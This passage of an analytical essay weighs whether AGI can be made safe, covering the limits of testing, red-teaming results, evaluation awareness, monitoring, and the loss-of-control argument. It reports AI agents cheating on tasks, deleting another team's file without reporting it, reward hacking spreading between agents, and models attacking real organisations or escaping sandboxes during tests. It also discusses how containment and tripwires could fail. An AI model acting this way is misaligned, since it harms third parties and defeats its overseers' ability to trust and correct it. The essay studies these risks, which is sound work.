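| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

A computer can quickly run 30,000 tests of a language model, though a person or another program has to grade the answers. But to show that a catastrophe happens less than once in a billion uses, testers would need about three billion trials without one.

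Every industry that reaches such figures combines tests with knowledge of the design. If a reactor has two shut-off systems that each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and nothing can disable both together, both will fail once in a million attempts. A few thousand trials of each system are enough to support that figure. Developers of neural networks have much less knowledge of this sort. They can put separate safeguards around a model, but a second copy of the same model would be a poor safeguard because it may well make the same mistake at the same moment.

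The bound also holds only for cases like those in the test. A model might fail on 0.1% of ordinary requests and on 20% of requests of some unusual kind. If the unusual kind makes up 0.1% of the test and 5% of real use, the test will show a failure rate of about 0.12%, while the real rate is about 1.1%. Drawing more test cases from the same pool would not correct the error. When the developer releases a new version, the earlier results are no longer direct evidence about the system people are using.

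### Two systems with a defined scope

An AI system for reading mammograms was given about as good a test as medicine has, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists using the system detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms.

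The system's narrow scope made this possible. It receives one kind of image from one population, each case has a right answer, and cancers that screening misses usually come to light later. The researchers could therefore count the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. This is an important check because some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. The count was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The system still fails, since about a fifth of the cancers in the AI group came to light only between screenings.

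Waymo's driverless cars have a wider but still definite job, which is to carry passengers on certain roads in certain cities. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injuries are common enough to make this comparison informative, but deaths are much rarer. There is roughly one death for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, so by the 3/*n* rule a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it had a lower death rate than human drivers.

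On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix.

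The ban is consistent with the crash record, because freeway closures make up such a tiny share of the 270 million miles that the average barely reflects how the cars handle them. Waymo's driving can be divided by type of road, so the state could ban the cars from freeways and leave them running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week. If a regulator discovered that a chatbot gave dangerous advice about chest pain, it would be much harder to withdraw only that use.

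### How developers test general models

Nobody can list everything people will do with a general model, so its developers mostly list possible harms and test for those. They publish the results in a system card, a long report that accompanies each new model. The card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) went through in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, covers subjects including biological threats, cyberattacks, influence campaigns and the behaviour of agents. Governments also test models, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) draws on the institute's tests of more than 30 systems in areas that include hacking, chemistry and biology.

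In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators check whether a model could give real help with something like making a weapon. They often switch off its safeguards so that a refusal doesn't hide an ability. A poor score is reassuring wherever the model is used, because a model that fails with every assistance in a laboratory can't succeed elsewhere. Evaluators therefore don't need to limit their conclusion to particular uses. But the reassurance lasts only while models do badly. OpenAI now rates Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, so the company has to rely on safeguards and on the model's conduct.

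Capability scores can also be too low or too high. Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed how far an awkward test harness can lower a score, and cheating can raise one. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but the audit showed that they solved only 26.1% without cheating, so the pass rate overstated their skill by more than half. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found far less cheating.

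#### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers still found a way past the rules of every system they tested.

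The security company Gray Swan runs public contests of this kind. In the one that ended on 27 November 2026, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Even 0.3% is not very low for a model that anyone can attack repeatedly. At that rate, if attempts were independent, somebody who made 1,000 of them would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The 3/*n* bound doesn't apply to these attacks, because attackers don't draw their requests at random from ordinary use.

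#### Rates of cheating

Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent told to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% and its older Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

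The title of Cawley's (2026) report, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, gives the usual reason for caring about deleted files. The inference is plausible, but 25 scenarios are not many to draw it from. Repeating a scenario improves the estimate for that scenario but provides little evidence about others. Even if a model never cheated in 25 scenarios drawn at random from real work, it could still always cheat in 11% of situations, by an exact version of the 3/*n* calculation. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, so even that bound does not strictly apply.

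How often an AI agent cheats can change drastically with its conditions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that tested agents one at a time and then deployed them as a team could underestimate the rate of cheating by a factor of twenty or more.

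#### Safety cases for general models

Some AI researchers want developers to write safety cases, as other industries do. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed that a developer could argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, or that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, they added that developers might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

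Khlaaf and West argue that what AI companies call safety cases often lack the features that make safety cases useful. Google DeepMind's framework uses the case to set a target, whereas in other industries someone outside the company sets the target first and the case shows that the product meets it. Companies also claim, for example, that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without saying how large, how likely or in what conditions. A claim this vague would not be acceptable from the manufacturer of a drug pump.

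The objection is sound, but companies could meet much of it. For instance, a developer could claim that an agent with a stated set of tools will take fewer than one unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks of stated kinds. Evaluators could check that claim, but it would cover only one deployment and not the model's other uses.

#### Monitoring after release

Once a model is in use, its developer can sample what people do with it. Companies now also use AI systems to monitor agents as they work and block harmful actions. In the AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) regard such monitoring as increasingly important because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended. They also found that many of the properties monitoring depends on are getting weaker, some faster than they had expected.

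Searches of past records can miss cases. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. In August the company found some transcripts that it had missed, including a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. This is fairly good evidence that few such cases remain undetected in those records, although it depends partly on Claude, which reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged.

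### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug pump, a model may recognize that it is probably being tested, so evaluators can't assume that it behaves the same way outside the test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. When AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

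Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, but in 96% of them its reasoning raises the possibility that it is being tested. A sceptic who discards all of those has 120 tests left, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. Discarding them all is probably too harsh, because a model can raise the possibility and still do exactly what it would have done otherwise.

Anthropic has tried to count the cases in which a model's awareness of being evaluated made a difference. It used tools that read the model's internal activity and had a judge score each transcript. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached the level at which awareness shapes a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says almost nothing about what the effect was. Awareness might have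 made the model behave better or worse than usual, or it might only have prompted a remark. Developers could learn more by comparing a model's behaviour on invented cases and on closely matched cases from real use.

A model may not always behave better when it suspects a test. In July 2026 AISI gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate in that set-up could be between roughly 10% and 35%.

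Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real, which is sensible because a model that wrongly believes it's in a simulation can do real damage.

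The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct", as quoted in Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*. This was partly because models exploited loopholes in the tests and more often told tests apart from real use.

### Whether testing is impossible or only incomplete

General systems can be tested to some extent. In Gray Swan's scenarios, one model cheated in fewer than one run in 100 and another in more than half, a difference that would matter to anyone choosing an agent.

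The remaining uncertainty about a specific, named use can usually be measured too. A company could take 3,000 real conversations in which people described chest pain, have doctors grade the answers, and report a failure rate with an upper bound, much as the Swedish researchers did for mammograms. It would have to repeat this for each new model and each important use, which would be expensive but possible.

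The 3/*n* bound cannot account for uses that no one has thought of, because testers can't sample them. It also cannot account for evaluation awareness, and the published evidence doesn't show how much that distorts the results. These gaps support Gebru and Torres's objection to products that companies offer to everyone for every purpose, but testing can still show whether a general model is safe enough for a particular job.

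Testing cannot rule out very rare disasters in narrow systems either, and developers understand small neural networks only somewhat better than large ones. But a narrow system's limited abilities restrict the damage it can do. A program for reading mammograms can do nothing worse than misread them, even if nobody understands how it works. An agent that can write software and use the internet has no comparable limit unless someone imposes one.

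## The argument from loss of human control

While Gebru calls the companies' products faulty and unreliable, the other main argument that AGI is unsafe assumes that AGI would work. If a system were very good at achieving its goals but had the wrong ones, people might be unable to stop it.

Giving the system a defined scope would not remove the danger of losing control of it. An agent built only to maximise one company's profits has a clear purpose but could still outwit the people trying to control it. Conversely, a chatbot that gives bad advice about chest pain is unsafe by Gebru and Torres's reasoning, but nobody expects it to escape human control.

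I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, set out part of the argument in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design an even better machine, which could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that such a machine would not be docile by default. Bostrom developed both ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented the bleakest version for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

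The argument has four premises:

1. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.
2. Resources and continued operation are useful for a very wide range of goals, including unintended ones.
3. A system better than people at most tasks could resist their attempts to correct it or switch it off.
4. AI that speeds up AI research could leave people little time to notice the problem and fix it.

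If all four are true, building such a system risks a permanent loss of control. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would kill everyone, but they limit the claim to systems built with "anything remotely like current techniques". They argue that nobody yet knows how to build a safe superintelligence, which is a weaker claim than that superintelligence is inherently unsafe.

### Goals that nobody intended

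Developers can ask for the wrong thing. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned that learning machines would carry out requests as literally as the monkey's paw does in the story. A man wishes on the paw for £200. His son then dies in an accident at work, and the company pays the family £200.

Training can also instil the wrong goal even when developers specify the right one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun. The agent earned its reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still dodging obstacles skilfully. Getting the coin and going right had earned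 the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not have taught the agent to pursue one rather than the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced, and for most of human history a taste for sugar helped them survive long enough to do it. Their descendants invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Neither would have been easy to predict from knowing only what evolution was selecting for.

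The comparison with evolution has limits, because developers can inspect a model partway through training and retrain it. Language models also learn from human writing what people usually mean by a request, so a modern model would be unlikely to mistake "get the coin" for "go right". But a system can understand what people want without pursuing it. In the simulated hacking exercise, for example, Mythos 5 often went ahead with attacks that it could recognise as harmful when researchers asked.

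A modest form of the first premise is therefore well supported: trained systems do pursue things their developers didn't intend. The rest of the argument requires a system to hold a goal steadily and defend it against its own developers, and there is much less evidence for that. The agent that deleted another team's file to free up space was doing its assigned job by unacceptable means and had no evident aim beyond the job.

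### Why keeping options open suits many goals

Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers were careful, it would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. It would not need to hate anyone to do this, because staying on and gaining computing power would help it win more games.

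Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation, keeping their present goals, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. He combined it with his orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be paired with almost any final goal.

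A small example shows why so many goals favour the same choice. A robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it switches itself off for good. If it goes right, it enters a hallway and can settle in room A, B or C. Each of the four outcomes has a reward, and the robot cares only about the long run, so it heads for whichever outcome has the highest. Now suppose someone chooses its goal by ranking the outcomes at random:

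| Highest-ranked outcome | Number of rankings | Best direction |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 6 | Left |
| Room A | 6 | Right |
| Room B | 6 | Right |
| Room C | 6 | Right |

Going right is best under 18 of the 24 rankings. With 1,000 rooms, switching itself off would be best for only one goal in 1,001. The robot avoids the switch because most things it might want are to the right, not because the calculation gives it a survival instinct.

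Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a general version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. For any goal that makes left the best choice, swapping the rewards assigned to "off" and room A produces a goal that makes right the best choice. At least as many goals therefore favour right as favour left, and the extra rooms put the goals that favour right in the majority.

They define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws. Money is powerful in the same sense because it helps with most things a person might want.

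In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost can reach only the "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other situations. For most ways of assigning rewards to those situations, including ones unrelated to the game's real score, a patient agent does best by avoiding the ghost. An agent that considered only its next step would have no general reason to avoid it.

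The theorem has several limits, most of which Turner and colleagues state themselves. It covers agents that act perfectly in environments with a finite number of states that they can fully observe, whereas real systems make mistakes and have incomplete information. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the result to many imperfect ways of making decisions, as long as changing some setting can redirect them towards different outcomes. Neither result establishes when an agent's pursuit of power would take power away from people. For example, a robot that avoids its off switch in an empty building keeps its options open without taking power from anyone.

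The theorem's most important limit is that "most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, while developers don't choose goals at random. Similarly, most printed pages are readable even though most possible strings of letters are gibberish. The theorem shows that an arbitrary goal is likely to favour keeping options open, but someone still has to show that training produces goals resembling arbitrary ones.

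*Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) explains why it is hard to make an agent safe to switch off by choosing the right reward for shutdown. If shutting down brings less reward than carrying on, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the off button. If it brings more, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by alarming its operators. If the rewards are equal, the agent has no reason to interfere, but also no reason to keep the button working. These problems arise for agents that calculate the best way to reach a fixed goal, which today's language models may or may not do.

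### How a system might resist correction

A system that wants to avoid being switched off may still be unable to. Alfonseca and colleagues summarise Bostrom's list of ways to limit what a superintelligence can do. Its operators could box it in by cutting off its connections to the world, make it depend on rewards they control, or stunt it with poor hardware or data. They could also set tripwires that shut it down when it does something alarming.

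Each method has an obvious weakness. A system that nobody can communicate with is useless, and one that people can communicate with might persuade or deceive them. A system promised a reward might not expect its keepers to deliver it. A tripwire detects only what its designers thought to look for, and a model that recognises a test may avoid setting off the tripwire. OpenAI's models got out of their sandbox in July 2026 while still well short of superintelligence. This is evidence that containment fails in practice, though a failure in one company's software doesn't show that all containment must fail.

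Yudkowsky often compares a contest between people and a superintelligence to chess. An amateur who plays a grandmaster can expect to lose without knowing what the winning moves will be. By the same reasoning, people can expect to lose to a superintelligence without being able to describe how.

In chess, however, both sides start with the same pieces. A grandmaster left with a king and two pawns would lose to a competent club player who had a full set. People start with control of the power stations, chip factories and armies, and they can use other AI systems to help monitor a suspect one. The argument depends partly on how much intelligence an AI would need to overcome such a handicap, which nobody has a good way to measure. The handicap shrinks as people connect AI systems to more of the economy.

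### AI that speeds up AI research

The fourth premise is about time. Suppose a company takes 12 months to produce a new generation of AI, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. Four generations would then take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 22.5 months, instead of 48 at a constant pace. If each generation saved only a tenth, the four would take about 41 months. If ideas became harder to find faster than AI became better at finding them, progress would slow down. Knowing that AI helps to build better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, isn't enough to tell which of these courses progress will follow.

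In September 2026 it was fair to ask for evidence, as the futurist Ramez Naam did in the title of *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, provided some in November after spending eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Its researchers interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

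The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

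Outsiders can't check the whole case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR took no payment for the work and was free to disclose that redactions had been made, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about data that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

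If the estimate is right, the effect on researchers themselves must be much larger than a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasoning. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.) It runs roughly as follows:

- Progress comes from bigger training runs and from better methods. If methods supplied half of the old growth and the other half has not changed, then doubling the total requires methods to improve three times as fast (0.5 + 1.5 = 2).
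- Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the work speeds up, making methods improve three times as fast takes nine times as much work, because 9 is the square of 3.
- The easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, so keeping it up takes more work still, perhaps ten times as much.

Cotra compares the result to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about twelve, but their estimate offers limited support because people judge their own speed badly. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but the trial is still a reason to distrust self-reports. Cotra's figure also depends on the assumption that work and computing matter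 equally.

An explosion requires the speed-up itself to keep growing, so a steady doubling would not be one. Cotra thinks the speed-up could keep growing, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. One year of faster progress is a short record for predicting that the pace will keep rising.

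Google DeepMind had reached a different conclusion about itself a month earlier in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for one of its models. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI was writing most of the company's production code, but that an internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

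By the end of November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a significant factor in the laboratory's stronger position among its rivals, according to *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026). His remark to a newspaper is weaker evidence than a measured index, and he had an interest in sounding competitive. The two companies may also differ in how much of their research they have handed to AI. Together, the reports make it likely that AI is speeding up research in at least one leading company, but they do not show how far this will go.

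Even without an explosion, a doubling in the pace of progress matters for safety. If outside researchers need six months to study how a model misbehaves, the company's models now advance in that time by what used to be a year's progress. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of this size. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had, basing this on what it expected of future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

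### Claims that control is impossible

All four premises could be true of today's methods and false of better ones. But some researchers argue that no method could ever work, which would make a superintelligence inherently unsafe.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the broadest case in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which describes how different self-driving cars might respond to a passenger's order to stop. A car under the passenger's explicit control might halt in the middle of a motorway. A more helpful one would work out what the passenger wanted and pull in at the next service station. A car that knew the passenger's interests better still might ignore the request and drive to the gym. The more the machine uses its own judgement, the less the passenger controls it, so Yampolskiy argues that people cannot have both full control and full safety.

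He also argues that no machine can obey every possible order, because if someone orders it to disobey, obeying that order would mean disobeying it. This is true, but it applies equally to soldiers and waiters, whom people direct well enough. The trade-off in the car example is more serious, though it too is an argument only against *full* control, and society accepts imperfect control over surgeons and nuclear reactors. Yampolskiy would answer that a small flaw could be fatal in a superintelligence. That may be so, but then the danger depends on how capable the system is and how large the flaw is, and no theorem determines either.

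Alfonseca and colleagues offer something closer to a proof. It goes like this:

1. Suppose somebody wrote a perfect checker, Harm, which could examine any program and its input and decide correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I and, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops.
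4. So by applying Harm to the new program, anyone could find out whether T stops.
5. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. So the perfect checker cannot exist.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, with the state of the world as its input, and concludes that nobody could compute whether to let it act.

The proof is valid, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer about *every* program, and nobody needs one. A program that prints "hello" and stops, for example, is easy to prove harmless. A cautious checker could approve only the programs it can prove safe and block the rest. It would block some harmless programs, but it would never let a harmful one through. The theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, or a rule that stops any program after a million steps.

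Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard such problems are with "busy beavers", simple imaginary computers that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them, and when the paper was written, about 40 cases were still unsettled for machines with five internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them, with a computer-checked proof covering the nearly 17 trillion possible five-state machines. The proof didn't require a method that works for machines of every size.

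Engineers can also write a program so that it is easy to check, which the theorem does not account for. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for restricted kinds of software such as train scheduling. They object that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics. But engineers could verify a different part of the system from the one that does the thinking. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the small core of an operating system, does what its specification requires, and later proofs showed that it keeps programs from interfering with one another. This guarantee holds whatever programs the core runs, as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

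The obstacles to verifying a large AI model are gaps in present knowledge, though these may prove very hard to close. Nobody can yet write "does not harm people" as a mathematical specification, and nobody understands a model's billions of learned weights well enough to prove much about what it will do.

### Whether capability brings dangerous goals

Critics of the argument say that its proponents project human ambition onto machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued that people seek dominance because they evolved as social primates, and that intelligence alone does not create this drive.

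Instrumental convergence was meant to answer this objection, and Turner and colleagues show that the answer does not depend on treating machines as people. The robot at the fork has no emotions or instincts, but it has a fixed ranking of final outcomes and plans perfectly to reach the best one. Critics can reasonably ask whether real systems are like that.

Marvin Minsky imagined that a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the whole planet into computing equipment. Claude models have since helped to settle the hypothesis, and no such thing happened. This is good evidence that a machine can do mathematics at the highest level without pursuing it by any means, but not that every such machine will show the same restraint. The problem turned out to be solvable with the computing power available, so even a machine willing to do anything to solve it would have had no need to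 seize more.

Commercial pressure works against human control. Customers want agents that keep working on a job for days and find ways around obstacles, and reinforcement learning rewards agents that finish. Because an oversight rule can also keep an agent from finishing, this training can teach agents to get around it. Developers could instead build systems that answer questions without pursuing goals, but the agents they now sell are designed to pursue them.

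### Fixing mistakes as they appear

People made flying safe by studying crashes and changing the next aircraft. AI developers similarly hope to find out how each generation of models goes wrong and correct the next before much is at stake. Google's newer model cheated less often on Gray Swan's tests, and testers now need more time to get past some models' safety rules, which is some evidence that this approach works. More capable models could also help with the research, speeding up alignment work along with everything else.

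Learning from failure works only if people can see the failures and survive them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would neither see the most important failure coming nor survive it, because a system that aimed to take control would have every reason to behave well until it could. Engineers could practise on weaker systems, but their first attempt with one strong enough to take control would have to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think alignment is more like launching a space probe, which nobody can repair after it leaves, than like aviation.

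How sharp that break would be depends on the pace of progress. If capability rises gradually, somewhat dangerous systems will probably fail in somewhat dangerous ways before much more dangerous ones exist, as they did in the break-ins of 2026. Those failures would warn people, who would still have to act on the warnings. If several generations of systems arrive within a few months, people may not learn from one in time for the next. This is why METR's estimate matters so much to both sides.

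### "AI as Normal Technology"

The most developed alternative to the whole argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" although both transformed society. They accept that AI is important but deny that it is a new kind of being, or that people need a technical breakthrough to keep it under control.

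Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is that AI will take effect slowly. A new method has to become a product, people have to adopt the product, and organisations have to change how they work before the method has much effect. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar timescale for AI, and think adoption will be slowest where mistakes are most serious, because regulators and customers will insist on evidence.

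They also distinguish intelligence from power. An AI system can affect the world only as far as people give it access, and people can limit that access without first solving alignment. Banks use audits, spending limits and second signatures rather than relying on the good character of every clerk. Comparable measures for AI include monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving an agent only the permissions its job requires. A system that misread its instructions badly enough to threaten humanity would probably have failed at smaller tasks already, and its owners would not have trusted it with larger ones.

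The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* says their policy advice may be right but rejects their reasoning. It argues that AI's effects can arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies, so its slow spread does not show that it is normal. That objection is fair, because earlier technologies such as electricity did not help to design better versions of themselves or try to escape from a laboratory.

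Two events of 2026 also count against the part of the case that relies on slow adoption to protect people. AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise, and METR's findings suggest that AI has spread fastest there. OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face from a test environment before any customer had adopted them, and slow adoption can't protect people from systems that do harm at that stage.

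The point about access is stronger. The break-in was a failure of containment, and tighter permissions are a sensible response whatever goals the models had. The third premise concerns whether such measures would work against a system much more capable than the measures' designers. The evidence doesn't justify Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that they would, or Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence that they would not.

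### How likely experts think it is

These disputes became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". People viewed his post more than 110 million times, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports his personal estimate that the chance of this happening within the next decade is more than 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

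In the same statement Hubinger said that the risk from present models was low. His worry is about a future superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports his assessment of present models. It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

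Other prominent researchers took similar positions. Semafor reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate". Paul Christiano, who had long expected that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Because he changed his mind, his warning is more informative than one from someone who has always been alarmed.

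These figures are judgments, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate the risk, as insurers do for house fires. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers and found a median estimate of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Researchers who were asked specifically about this outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI gave a median of 10%, even though loss of control is only one of its possible causes.

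Breaking an estimate into parts makes the disagreements easier to see. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of six steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened by 2070:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building powerful, goal-directed AI becomes feasible | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
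| Building it so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building it so that it does | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This leads to the disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to about 5%, and Carlsmith soon raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Someone who now regards the first step as certain and keeps his other figures gets about 8%. Doubling the figures for the difficulty of alignment and for disempowerment as well raises the result to about 32%. Two people's estimates can therefore differ by a factor of six even if they disagree about only three steps. Splitting an argument into many steps can also make its conclusion look less likely than it is, because people hesitate to assign probabilities close to 100%.

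## Competition between developers and the case for oversight

Even if engineers could make AGI safe given enough time, people might still build a dangerous system. The companies best placed to build AGI are competing, and safety work uses time and computing power that could help them finish first. The winner would keep most of the reward, while everyone would share the harm if the system went wrong. Each company therefore has a reason to take more risk than it would without rivals. People who make this argument conclude that someone outside the companies has to set limits. The argument is about developers' incentives, so it applies whether the danger comes from a machine that resists control or from a faulty product.

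### A race between two teams

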